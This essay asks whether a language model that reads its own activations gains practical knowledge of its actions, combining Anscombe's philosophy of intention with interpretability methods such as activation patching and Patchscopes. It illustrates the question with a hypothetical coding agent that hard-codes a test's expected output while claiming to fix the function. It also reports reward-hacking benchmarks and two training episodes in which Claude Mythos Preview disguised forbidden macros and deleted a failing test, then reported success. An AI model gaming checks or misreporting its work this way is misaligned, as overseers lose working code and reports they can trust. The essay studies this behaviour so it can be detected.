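# Models Reading Their Own Activations, and Whether That Gives Them Practical Knowledge

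## The question, and what a model's activations are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain because they contain information about what the model is working on but people cannot easily decode them. Since 2024, starting with the methods Patchscopes and SelfIE, researchers have used language models to describe activations in words. The describing model can be a copy of the model whose activations it describes.

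The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe held that a person who acts intentionally knows what they are doing without observing it, and she called this practical knowledge. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate the idea with a man sketching a robot, who does not learn what he is drawing by watching his hand. If he had to consult a brain scan to find out, something would be wrong with his relation to his own action. A language model that reads its own activations may be in roughly the same position as a man who needs the scan, and it is not obvious what kind of knowledge it would get.

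### The hard-coded test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a function. The function should count the working days between any two dates, but it returns wrong counts. The project's only test calls the function with one pair of dates and checks that it returns 21. The agent replaces the body of the function with a line that always returns 21. The test passes, and the agent writes to the developer, "I am fixing the function."

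Meanwhile, a colleague has saved an activation from the run, just before the agent wrote the new line, and had a second copy of the model describe it. The description is "hard-code the expected output". Such a description is called a *reading*. The *target model* is the model whose activation is described, and the *explainer model* is the one that writes the reading. *Self-interpretation* means using a model, or a copy of it, to produce readings of that model's own activations.

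The developer has only the agent's message to go on, and so has a false belief about what the agent is doing. The colleague with the reading seems to know. It is harder to say whether the agent knows, because the mismatch between its message and the reading does not show that it lied. If it lied, it knew what it was doing and reported something else. But it could also have produced "I am fixing the function" because those words usually follow a request for a repair, without the state behind the new line of code influencing the sentence at all. In that case, the colleague would know something about the agent's action that the agent could not state.

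In the next case, the agent has the colleague's tool. It runs the tool on its own activations, receives the words "hard-code the expected output", and writes, "I am hard-coding the expected output." This time the sentence is true. But the colleague could have said the same about the agent from the same reading, so it is hard to say whether the agent now has anything that the colleague lacks.

The behaviour in this example is common enough that researchers have built tests for it. They usually call it reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives coding agents a folder with a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. An agent can cheat by copying the expected answers into its solution, by having the solution read them from the file, or by editing the tests. To help catch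 this, the benchmark withholds a random 30 per cent of the original test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives recent coding models the same tools and instructions, on tasks hard enough to provoke reward hacking, so that differences in behaviour reflect differences in training.

*TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, lists signs an auditor should look for, including values in the code that match values in the tests and branches that apply to exactly the inputs the tests use. The auditor then changes such an input slightly and checks the result. In the working-days case, moving one date by a week would reveal that the function is broken, so nobody needs activations to discover that. The activation reading adds a claim about what the agent was trying to do, and on that subject *TestJack* treats the agent's own written remarks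 only as supporting evidence.

Those remarks are often more candid than the one in the example. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, collected 681 runs that two automated judges both labelled as reward hacking, and had another model classify what the agents had written during them. In 92.4 per cent of the runs the text showed at least some awareness of the problem, though this generous figure includes general talk of overfitting. In 59.3 per cent the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid, and in 42.7 per cent it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. So coding agents that cheat often write down what they are doing, though the agent in the example did not.

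The closest real counterparts are two training episodes that Anthropic describes in the public system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. The model's text contained no reasoning about a grader, but readings of its activations at the variable included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In the other episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. Its repair broke a sixth test, and it deleted that test's file, reasoning in its text that removing a file differs from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. Readings at about 10 per cent of the tokens concerned a grader, which the model's text never mentioned. A second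 method of inspecting activations found a feature associated with knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspects that this method was too coarse to find one. Importantly, Anthropic did not test whether the states behind the readings affected what the model wrote.

### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the model then computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far:

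$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

A program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. A *forward pass* is one run through the network, from the input text to the probabilities. This loop produces both the line that returns 21 and the sentence "I am fixing the function", one token at a time.

The network's computation on a given text depends on its *weights*, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. Training adjusts the weights, at first so that the model predicts a very large amount of text more accurately. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. They can also fine-tune a copy of a model for a specialized task, such as describing activations.

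The weights normally stay fixed while a model is in use. Activations are temporary states that belong to a particular computation, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Two copies of a model have the same weights but compute different activations when they process different texts. In the working-days case, if the agent hard-codes an answer in one run and writes a proper function in another, the difference must lie in the text and the activations, because the weights are the same in both runs.

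Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that consist of a stack of *layers*. Each token enters the stack as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which at first carries information about that token alone. Every layer then adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

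$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors output by the previous layer. The first addition comes from *attention*, which brings in information from other positions in the text. In these models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The second addition comes from a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Because each layer adds to the existing vectors, they form a running total, called the *residual stream*, that every later layer can read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

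An *activation* is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position while it processes a text. A model with 80 layers that processes 1,000 tokens computes 80,000 such vectors in the residual stream. A reading usually concerns only one or a few of them, so its content can depend on which ones the investigator chose.

The equations also allow the agent to draw on its earlier activations, unaided, when it reports what it is doing. When it writes "I am fixing the function", attention gives it access to activations at earlier positions, including those it computed while writing the line that returns 21. Experiments are needed to determine whether its message actually draws on them.

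### Patching an activation from one run into another

Researchers can interfere with a forward pass. In *activation patching*, an experimenter overwrites some of the activations in one run with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of studying how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and substitutes the saved activations at a chosen place in the network. The rest of the pass proceeds as usual. If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", that place handles information about which landmark the sentence describes. The two prompts share their grammar and general topic, so the experiment doesn't show where the model handles those.

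The size of the effect is a simple difference. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, if $M$ is some measure of the output, such as how far the model favours "Rome" over "Paris", then the effect of patching the components $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where the first term comes from the ordinary run and the second from the run with the substitute activations $\tilde{h}_S$. The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activations from a run that shows some behaviour into one that does not tests whether those activations suffice to produce it, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different answers, for instance when a network has two components either of which can do the job. A close relative of patching adds a vector to the existing activation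 instead of replacing it, which pushes the computation towards whatever the vector stands for.

Patching can also produce a reading. The experimenter copies an activation from the agent's run into a second run and prompts the model to describe what is at the patched position. The text generated in the second run is the reading. In the example, the colleague did this with the activation saved just before the token "21" and got "hard-code the expected output".

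The agent's code may not have come from anything the reading describes. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word or does anything with it. The working-days case may be similar. The test, with its expected value of 21, is part of the text the agent has processed, so it would leave traces in the activations even if the agent were writing an honest repair. An explainer model could turn those traces into a plausible story about hard-coding. Readings also contain errors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's report, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues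 (2026) found that their readings made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate.

For this example, we therefore stipulate that the reading is accurate and that the state it describes helps cause the action. Patching makes the second condition precise. If someone replaced that activation with one from a run in which the agent writes a general solution, the agent would no longer write the line that returns 21. The philosophical question remains, because even an accurate reading of a state that drives the action might be the wrong kind of thing to give an agent knowledge of what it is doing.

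### A conditional question

Researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions at all. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and find strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world. They also ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they might be, but Goldstein and Levinstein judge the data inconclusive. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers have no agreed way of settling such disputes. They do reject the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else, because a system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does. Zhang and Varshney are much more sceptical, holding that AI systems lack consciousness and so cannot take part in asking for and giving reasons, and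 that even a convincing explanation from a model only simulates one.

The question about self-interpretation is conditional, so we can ask it without first settling whether models have intentions. If some of a model's states deserve to be called intentions, what kind of knowledge of its own actions would the model gain by reading its activations? Evidence that models plan parts of their text ahead gives the condition some support, and the condition doesn't assume that models are conscious. Readers who side with Zhang and Varshney will think the condition is false, but they can still ask what would follow if it were true.

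One possible answer is that the agent with the tool knows what it is doing only as the colleague does, by observing something that happens to be itself. The other is that the agent, unlike the colleague, can use what it reads to decide what to do, so its knowledge helps make the action what it is.

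## What practical knowledge is

The idea that an agent's knowledge can help make its action what it is comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She first considers how expressions of intention differ from estimates of the future, and then asks which actions are intentional. She makes the claim about knowledge later, to resolve a difficulty that her own examples create.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. "Why?" can also ask for a cause or for evidence. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause of the movement but no reason for making it. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" and explains that she has not studied gives evidence for a prediction. If she had explained that she wanted to annoy her father, the same words would have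 expressed an intention. The question still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason".

A person can reject the question "Why are you doing that?" by replying "I did not know I was doing that." If a visitor leans on a doorbell and someone asks why he is ringing it, he may say that he had no idea he was. In that case he was not ringing it intentionally. So on this account, a person who does something intentionally must know that they are doing it.

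However, one action has many true descriptions, and the agent may know it under only some of them. In Anscombe's main example, a man works the handle of a pump that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so, and the people in the house are the leaders of a murderous state. The man is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. He does each of these in order to do the next, so if we ask why he is moving his arm, he says that he is pumping, and if we ask why he is pumping, he says that he is filling the house's supply. For Anscombe this is one action, and it is intentional under all four descriptions. His movements also cast a face-like shadow on a rockery. Even if he notices the shadow, he is not casting it intentionally, because he does nothing in order to cast it.

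Similarly, by writing one line of code, the agent in the working-days case might intentionally make the test pass and unintentionally leave the function broken. Whether an agent knows what it is doing therefore depends on which description of the action we mean.

The man at the pump cannot settle which descriptions of his action are intentional just by saying so. Suppose he says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his usual job. Anscombe suggests telling him that the poison is old and won't work. If he was only pumping, he has no reason to mind, but if he meant to poison people, he will be dismayed or will go and find fresh poison. She admits that the test is imperfect, since he might hide his reaction or drop the plan. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, points out that the test assumes that someone who is doing a thing intentionally uses the knowledge that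 they are doing it to keep it on course.

### Knowledge without observation

The man at the pump can say what he is doing without looking. Anscombe calls this knowledge without observation and introduces it with the example of limb position. People normally know whether their knee is bent without looking or working it out from separate sensations. The example was Wittgenstein's, and Teichmann's *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces how Anscombe extended the idea from limbs to intentions.

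So far the claim only rules out one way of knowing. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, argues that limb position is a poor model for the knowledge people have of their actions. Suppose a woman believes that her knee is bent, then looks and sees that it is straight. She corrects the belief. What she thinks about her leg's position does not determine it. The same is true of the muscle jerk that people sometimes feel as they fall asleep. Anscombe uses the jerk as an example of a movement that a person knows about without observation but does not make intentionally.

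Her positive claim is that practical knowledge is productive, meaning that it helps to bring about, or make up, the thing the person knows. A person's knowledge of their limb position can satisfy the negative claim without satisfying the positive one. A language model that reported its own states correctly with no instrument would also satisfy only the negative claim. Readers of *Intention* have often treated the two claims as one or discussed only the negative one, and Schwenkler thinks this has obscured the more important half of the theory. The two are easy to confuse in the book. He cites Anselm Müller, who counted six different characterisations of an agent's knowledge in it, including "without observation".

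The positive claim answers a problem about how far a person's knowledge of their own action extends. Someone hears a noise and calls out, "What are you doing?", and the other person answers, "Opening the window." Anscombe counts this answer as an expression of knowledge without observation, though anyone in the room could check by looking whether the window is opening. In her view, the agent and the onlooker know the same event. She rejects as mad the account that the agent knows two things in two ways, her intention from within and the window's movement by sight. That account turns willing into something like staring at an object and wishing it to move. Anscombe therefore has to explain how the agent knows the event without observing it.

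### The shopper and the detective

In Anscombe's example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words on them. Suppose both say "butter" but the man bought margarine. The detective's list is wrong, and he should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, so changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not fix it. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether his wife wrote the list, as an order, or he wrote it himself, as an expression of his intention.

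Anscombe describes this kind of error with a phrase from the Greek philosopher Theophrastus: "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment". The phrase also applies to a person who says to himself, "Now I press Button A", and presses Button B. We say that he pressed the wrong button, not that he described his action badly. She thinks modern philosophers miss this because they hold an "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge", on which the facts always come first and knowledge has to match them.

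Schwenkler uses the example to ask what someone would do after discovering a mistake. If a shopper who means to buy butter discovers that he has picked up margarine, he will put it back and look for butter unless he changes his mind. Another man picks up the same packet just to identify it, and at first he also believes it is butter. When he discovers that it is margarine, he revises his judgement but has no reason to put the packet down. Only the shopper's belief was guiding what he did.

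Moran questions how much the lists can explain. A shopping list directs purchases the man has not yet made, so it fits knowledge of what one is going to do better than knowledge of what one is doing now. A list is also not yet knowledge, since the shopper could carry a good one and buy nothing. The example shows whether the thought or the action is mistaken when the two disagree, but it does not explain how such a thought can be knowledge of what is actually happening.

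### Building by orders alone

In section 45, Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see. He receives no reports and does everything by giving orders. He must settle every detail in the right order, whereas someone only wondering how to put up such a building could leave many details open. Anscombe says his knowledge of what is done is practical knowledge. She concedes that he would need a superhuman imagination, and that real directors constantly rely on reports and their senses.

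Writing with one's eyes shut is an ordinary human example of practical knowledge. A woman who writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard this way knows what she is writing, though she can't see the words. Anscombe says the woman's knowledge would have been the same even if the chalk had failed and no words had appeared. She then asks how, in that case, it can be knowledge of what happens.

One response is to treat "I am writing 'I am a fool'" as a kind of command to oneself. A command specifies what is to be done, so it is not refuted when the chalk fails. Schwenkler finds a similar view in Eric Marcus's work, but objects that "I am writing on the board" also answers the question whether anyone is writing on the board, which a command could not do. He therefore reads Anscombe as accepting that nobody can know what is false. Her text supports this reading. When she imagines a hole in the pipe between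 the pump and the house, she says that the man's claim to be replenishing the water supply is not true. On this reading, the woman with the failing chalk does not know that she is writing the words. Her case is still unusual because the mistake is in her performance, and she will try to correct it by writing again.

Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, agrees that a failed performance destroys practical knowledge. She adds that the agent may also have made an ordinary error, because people who act usually have beliefs about what is happening as well as practical knowledge, and these beliefs can be false.

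On this reading, practical knowledge depends on facts outside the agent's mind. Schwenkler distinguishes two ways of losing it. The man at the pump may have chosen a sensible method that doesn't work, for example because the pipe leaks. Or he may have reasoned from a false belief, such as that the pump supplies this house when it supplies a different one. In both cases he sincerely but wrongly believes that he is poisoning the party leaders.

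### What kind of cause

In section 48, Anscombe sums up the positive claim with a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", while speculative knowledge "is derived from the objects known". Aquinas was explaining how God knows the world. Human beings usually know things by taking in how they already are, but creation depends on God, so his knowledge of it has to come first. Aquinas compares this to an architect, whose knowledge of a house comes before the house, while other people learn about the house by looking at it once it exists.

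According to Schwenkler, Aquinas holds that knowledge can be practical in three respects. Its object may be something the knower can produce, such as a house. The knower may be considering how to produce it. And the knower may be considering it in order to produce it, not only to find out what is true. If a builder works out how to build a certain house purely out of interest, the builder's knowledge is practical in the first two respects but not the third.

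Schwenkler thinks two conditions matter most for knowledge of one's own intentional action: the action must be within the agent's power, and the knowledge must serve the purpose of doing it. He illustrates the second with a person who has been pushed down a bank, knows they are sliding, and could stop but lets it happen. The slide is within their power, but their knowledge of it does not serve the purpose of keeping it going, so they are not sliding intentionally.

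Philosophers still disagree about what "cause" means here. In Aristotle's terms, an efficient cause is what produces a change, as a blow from an axe brings down a tree. A formal cause is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, roughly as meaning makes marks on a page a word. Hobbes explained action by an efficient cause, a thought of where to go that comes first, inside the person, and sets the limbs moving. David Velleman reads Anscombe's phrase as a claim of this kind, and complains that her view looks "not just causally perverse but epistemically mysterious". Campbell replies that Anscombe plainly means a formal cause. A woman who is unaware that she is drinking her coffee is not drinking it intentionally. Drinking it intentionally depends on her knowing that she is doing so, and the explanation need not include any earlier event in her head.

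Schwenkler develops the formal reading with the example of a woman called Vashti, who is moving her hand in order to crack an egg, in order to make a soufflé, in order to give her daughter breakfast. Without her understanding of what she is doing, the same movements could be part of making an omelette or preparing lunch, because nothing in the movements alone makes cracking the egg a means to a soufflé.

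However, he also sees a gap in this reading, which he illustrates with an example of Wittgenstein's that Anscombe discusses. Some leaves, blown about by the wind, say to themselves, "Now I'll go this way... now I'll go that way." Even if each thought fits each movement perfectly, the leaves are not acting, because the wind would have carried them to the same places whatever they thought. If practical knowledge only supplied a description, it could have as little effect on the agent's movements as the leaves' thoughts have on theirs. Schwenkler concludes that the agent's thought must also guide the movements. In *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter of his later book on *Intention*, he argues that Anscombe meant both kinds of cause.

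Efficient causation is not enough either. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes the fall, but he doesn't let go intentionally. So the most plausible view is the combined one, on which the agent's conception of the action both steers it and gives it its order of means and ends.

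In the working-days case, activation patching could therefore show that a state is an efficient cause of the line that returns 21, but not whether that state is the agent's own understanding of what it is doing.

### Acting intentionally without knowing it

The standard objection to the knowledge condition is Donald Davidson's example of the carbon copier. A man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible copies with carbon paper. He does not know, or even believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. But Davidson says that if he is succeeding, he is certainly making the ten copies intentionally.

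Michael Thompson replies that in ordinary life the man would check the stack afterwards and redo the copies that failed. A man who works this way is making ten copies all along, and he knows it. If he has only one attempt, his success is like winning a lottery. Will Small makes a similar point with an untrained runner who tries to run a mile in four minutes. If the runner managed it, he would do so by luck, and people don't do intentionally what they do by luck.

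Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, accept that Davidson's case invites this reply, so they look for one in which skill explains the success. They choose the baseball player Albert Pujols, who in 2003 got a hit in 35.9 per cent of his official attempts, compared with 26.3 per cent for the average player. He had 212 hits that year, and it is hard to believe that he made none of them intentionally. But as he swings, he does not know that he is getting a hit, even if he believes it and is right, because he fails in nearly two-thirds of similar attempts. Shepherd and Carter explain the difference through what epistemologists call safety, the condition that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. A person can do something intentionally even when they could easily have failed. They add everyday cases,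 such as shaving over a rough patch of skin without drawing blood.

Shepherd and Carter argue that other theories of knowledge, which do not require safety, give the same result. If knowledge has to come from a reliable ability to form true beliefs, for example, that ability's success rate must be closer to 90 per cent than to 40.

A more Anscombean reply is that practical knowledge concerns an action in progress. Someone can be making a soufflé without ever finishing it, and Thompson says that they know what they are doing even if a hydrogen bomb goes off before they are done. Shepherd and Carter ask what role the chance of success then plays. If it plays none, Thompson has no reason to compare the copier with someone who buys a lottery ticket. If it does matter, a batter who usually fails has the same problem as the copier.

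Juan Piñeros Glasscock reaches a similar result with the example of a man who mops a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier. At the start he knows that he is cleaning the floor, and by the end he is only moving dirt around. At some point in between, he is still cleaning the floor but is so close to no longer cleaning it that he cannot know that he is. Schwenkler agrees that the condition does not always hold, though in his 2019 book he calls the exceptions decidedly unusual. Shepherd and Carter's view is more plausible here, since every day people attempt things that they often fail at.

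The counterexamples are compatible with a weaker condition, that an agent acting intentionally must have some conception of what it is doing. Pujols, the copier and the man with the mop all know what they are trying to do, and this conception guides their movements. They lack only assurance that they are succeeding. The visitor who leaned on the bell, by contrast, had no idea that he was ringing it. The counterexamples therefore don't help to show that an agent could intentionally hard-code a test result with no conception of what it was doing.

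### Belief and inference

Other philosophers accept that people have special knowledge of their actions but explain it in more familiar terms. Velleman and Kieran Setiya are cognitivists about intention, which means they think an intention is, or includes, a kind of belief. On this view, a person who intends to open the window believes that she is opening it or is going to, and this belief, unlike most, moves her to make it true. She forms it in deciding what to do, so she does not need to observe anything. Because the intention produces the action, so does the belief. Cognitivism can thus accommodate both the negative and the positive claim, if "cause" is taken in the efficient sense.

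The copier is also a problem for cognitivism, because he seems to intend to make ten copies without believing that he is making them. Cognitivists also have to explain what entitles someone to hold a belief before there is evidence for it. Setiya appeals to the person's knowledge of how to do the thing in question.

Campbell raises a different objection. A woman who is drinking her coffee may know that she is also spilling some of it. If she knows both things by believing them, Campbell asks, why is only the belief about drinking productive? The cognitivist can answer that only this belief is also an intention, and Campbell allows that an explanation along these lines is possible. But she prefers to say that practical knowledge involves an intention where ordinary knowledge involves a belief. She supports this with John Hyman's view that knowledge is the ability to use a fact as a reason,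 since either a belief or an intention can underlie that ability. This means giving up the widely held assumption that whoever knows something believes it.

Sarah Paul, in *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009), defends a more deflationary account, on which people infer what they are doing. An agent knows what she intends, has some idea of how reliably she carries out similar intentions in similar circumstances, and concludes that she is doing what she intends. The inference is usually so easy that she does not notice making it. This account fits the copier case well, because he knows his intention but has too little reason to think that the pressure is reaching the last sheet, so he draws no confident conclusion. It also explains why an agent usually knows what she is doing sooner than an onlooker, who has to work out her intention from her behaviour.

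A drawback of Paul's account is that knowledge of the action no longer produces it. The intention produces the action, and the knowledge is a conclusion about the likely result. For Anscombe, this splits the agent's knowledge in the way she rejected in the case of the window. But her rejection doesn't refute Paul's account, which explains the examples without a special kind of knowledge. If Paul is right, an agent and an observer differ mainly in their evidence, and an observer with good enough access to the agent's intentions could come close to the agent's position. Even so, only the agent can form the intention. Paul's account also leaves open how the agent knows what she intends, and the inference depends on that knowledge.

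### Help from the senses

Anscombe allows that observation helps people to act. She compares its role to that of the eyes in writing. A writer uses her eyes to keep the lines straight but does not need them to learn what she is writing. Anscombe says that any operation involves two kinds of knowledge. Practical knowledge is the account the agent could give of what she is doing without appeal to observation, and the other kind is an account of what is happening at that moment to the material she is working on.

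John McDowell thinks that this separation cannot always hold. Practical knowledge may need observation if it is to extend to events in the world. In his example, a person pushes a boulder down a hill and loses sight of it over the brow. She has to look to find out how far it has got. He thinks she may learn by observation that the boulder is moving, while knowing practically that its movement is the execution of her intention.

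Haddock replies in *Knowledge Aided by Observation* that no reader of Anscombe denies that observation can help, and that the hard part is to say how. It cannot help by supplying a premise. Someone could see that a certain body is ringing a bell, realise that the body is her own, and conclude, "I am ringing the bell." Her conclusion would be true and about herself, but she would be in the same position as the visitor who learned it from someone else. Adding an intention to what she has observed does not help if she needs another inference of this kind to join the two.

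Haddock proposes instead that someone who opens a window that she can see has a single piece of knowledge with two sides. She sees the window as the thing she is acting on. This proposal requires that seeing a thing while acting on it differs in form from merely looking at it. Haddock argues for that difference mainly by showing the problems that follow from denying it, and calls the assumption that there is no such difference a prejudice.

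Schwenkler goes further than either of them and drops the negative claim as Anscombe understood it. Suppose the man at the pump has heard that the pipe often breaks, and someone gives him a device that displays the level of poison in the house's water. He pumps, sees the level rise, and so knows that he is poisoning the supply. If asked how he knows, he would point to the display. Schwenkler still counts this as practical knowledge, because the man uses it to guide what he is doing. If the level stopped rising, he would look for the fault or try something else. For Schwenkler, knowledge is practical because of its role in the action, whatever its source. He still thinks that in one sense the man is not observing himself, since an observer in the full sense watches something that happens independently of him.

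This account is the most favourable to the idea that an agent could gain practical knowledge from an instrument. But the man already knew what he meant to be doing, and needed the display only to find out whether he was succeeding. Schwenkler still requires the agent to know what he means to be doing. He contrasts this case with Velleman's example of a man who is walking along a street and suddenly realises that he has no idea what he is doing. The walker can see that he is walking, and in which direction, and could list any number of other true facts about himself. But as Moran remarks, he lacks whatever would enable him to pick out from these facts what he is doing. He can't learn this by looking harder, and has to remember his purpose or adopt one.

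### Marks of practical knowledge

The marks below hold on most of these accounts, though Paul would deny the third, and Anscombe and Schwenkler disagree about the fifth. No single mark is enough to make knowledge practical. For example, people know the position of their limbs without observation, but this knowledge does not put the limbs where they are.

1. The agent can answer the question "Why?" about the action, under the description in question, by saying what further thing it is for or that it is for nothing in particular.
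2. When the agent's statement of what it is doing and what it actually does come apart, the agent treats the action as the thing to correct, unless it changes its mind.
3. The agent's conception of the action guides it while it is under way and gives it its order of means and ends. Without that conception, the agent would be doing something else, or would not be acting intentionally.
4. The action is within the agent's power, and the agent's thought about it serves the purpose of doing it as well as that of getting the facts right.
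5. The agent does not have to discover what it is trying to do by observing itself, though it may have to look to find out whether it is succeeding.

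## Reading activations without training: Patchscopes and SelfIE

The colleague in the working-days case got a description of the agent's activation in ordinary words. Before 2024, researchers mostly couldn't get such descriptions. They could train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect some property in an activation, but a probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. They could also use the *logit lens*, which converts an activation from the middle of the network into next-token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. This needs no training, but it yields single tokens and works poorly on early layers.

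*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) proposed at about the same time that a language model could describe activations. Both start from the fact that language models can already repeat, summarise and answer questions about text in a prompt. If an activation can take the place of the text, a model may be able to do the same with the activation, without further training.

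### How a Patchscope works

A Patchscope uses two runs. In the first, a model $\mathcal{M}$ processes a source prompt $S$, and the experimenter picks the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at token position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The list $(S, i, \mathcal{M}, \ell)$ therefore identifies the activation. In the second run, a model $\mathcal{M}^*$ processes a different prompt $T$. The experimenter chooses a position $i^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$ in this run, and a function $f$ that converts the activation if it needs converting. The list $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$ specifies the second run, and the patch itself is a replacement:

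$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

Ghandeharioun and colleagues use the word "target" for the second run, which can cause confusion. In the terms used so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the target model and $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the explainer model. They are often the same model, and $f$ then usually leaves the activation as it is. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run $\mathcal{M}$ on $S$ and save the chosen activation.
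2. Apply $f$ to it, if the two runs need different formats.
3. Run $\mathcal{M}^*$ on $T$ as far as layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the activation at position $i^*$ with the saved one, and let the run continue and generate text.

In the working-days case, $S$ is all the text the agent has processed before it writes "21", and $i$ is the last position in that text. The layer $\ell$ might be the fortieth of eighty. $T$ might be a request to describe an item "x", with $i^*$ as the position of the "x".

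Several older methods are Patchscopes with particular settings. The logit lens, for example, patches into the final layer, where the target prompt $T$ makes no difference because no layers remain to use it. When the patch goes into an earlier layer, the prompt affects the output, and most of what is new in the paper comes from the choice of prompt.

The *token-identity prompt* repeats a few tokens and ends at the position to be patched, as in "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". This pattern makes the model likely to output the token that the patched activation represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the prompt on four models, measuring how often the output matched the token that the model would have produced next in the first run. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt did better than the logit lens and a trained variant of that lens, by up to 98 per cent in layers 18 to 22. The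 next token can therefore often be read well before the last layer. In the working-days case, the prompt would probably return "21", which is correct but gives the colleague little information about what the agent is doing.

The *entity-description prompt* is a list of names with short descriptions, beginning "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor". The list has a third entry, for Samsung, and ends with an "x". The experimenter replaces the activation at the "x" with the one being studied, and the model continues the list by describing whatever it decodes from that activation.

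### Results with Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the entity-description prompt to track how a model identifies whom a name refers to. At the last word of "Alexander the Great", the model starts with only "Great" and adds information from the other words layer by layer. The readings below come from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights.

| Layer | What the reading describes | Words taken into account, as the researchers interpret it |
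|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Britain | "Great" |
| 2 | The Wall Street Crash of 1929 | "the Great" |
| 3 | A Wall Street bubble, explained as the Great Depression | "the Great" |
| 4 | Wall Street, in New York | "the Great" |
| 5 | Alexander the Great, ruler in antiquity | "Alexander the Great" |

The middle rows require a generous interpretation. Only the third reading mentions the Depression, and the researchers supplied the link for the other two. The general trend is better supported. The researchers used 200 very popular and 200 obscure names, and found that the readings for Vicuna 13B, another open model, grew more similar to Wikipedia's descriptions over the first five layers.

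After that the similarity slowly fell, and the method may be responsible. For "Paris Hilton", the readings described a type of pasta, then the hotel chain, and then correctly described the socialite at layers 5 and 6. From layer 7 on they described the letter "x", for example as a placeholder for a variable. When the experimenter patches at layer 7, the activations that the model computed for "x" in the lower layers remain and can still affect later tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. A bad reading can therefore come from the second run even when the activation is informative.

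Other prompts extract one particular fact. With "The largest city in x", the experimenter patches in an activation for "United States" in place of x and checks whether the model writes "New York City". On twelve such tasks, the Patchscope was significantly more accurate than a trained probe on six and clearly worse on one. It named a company's chief executive in 47.8 per cent of cases, against 5.0 per cent for the probe. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted the Patchscope as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer, but allowed the probe only one guess. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few to train a probe on.

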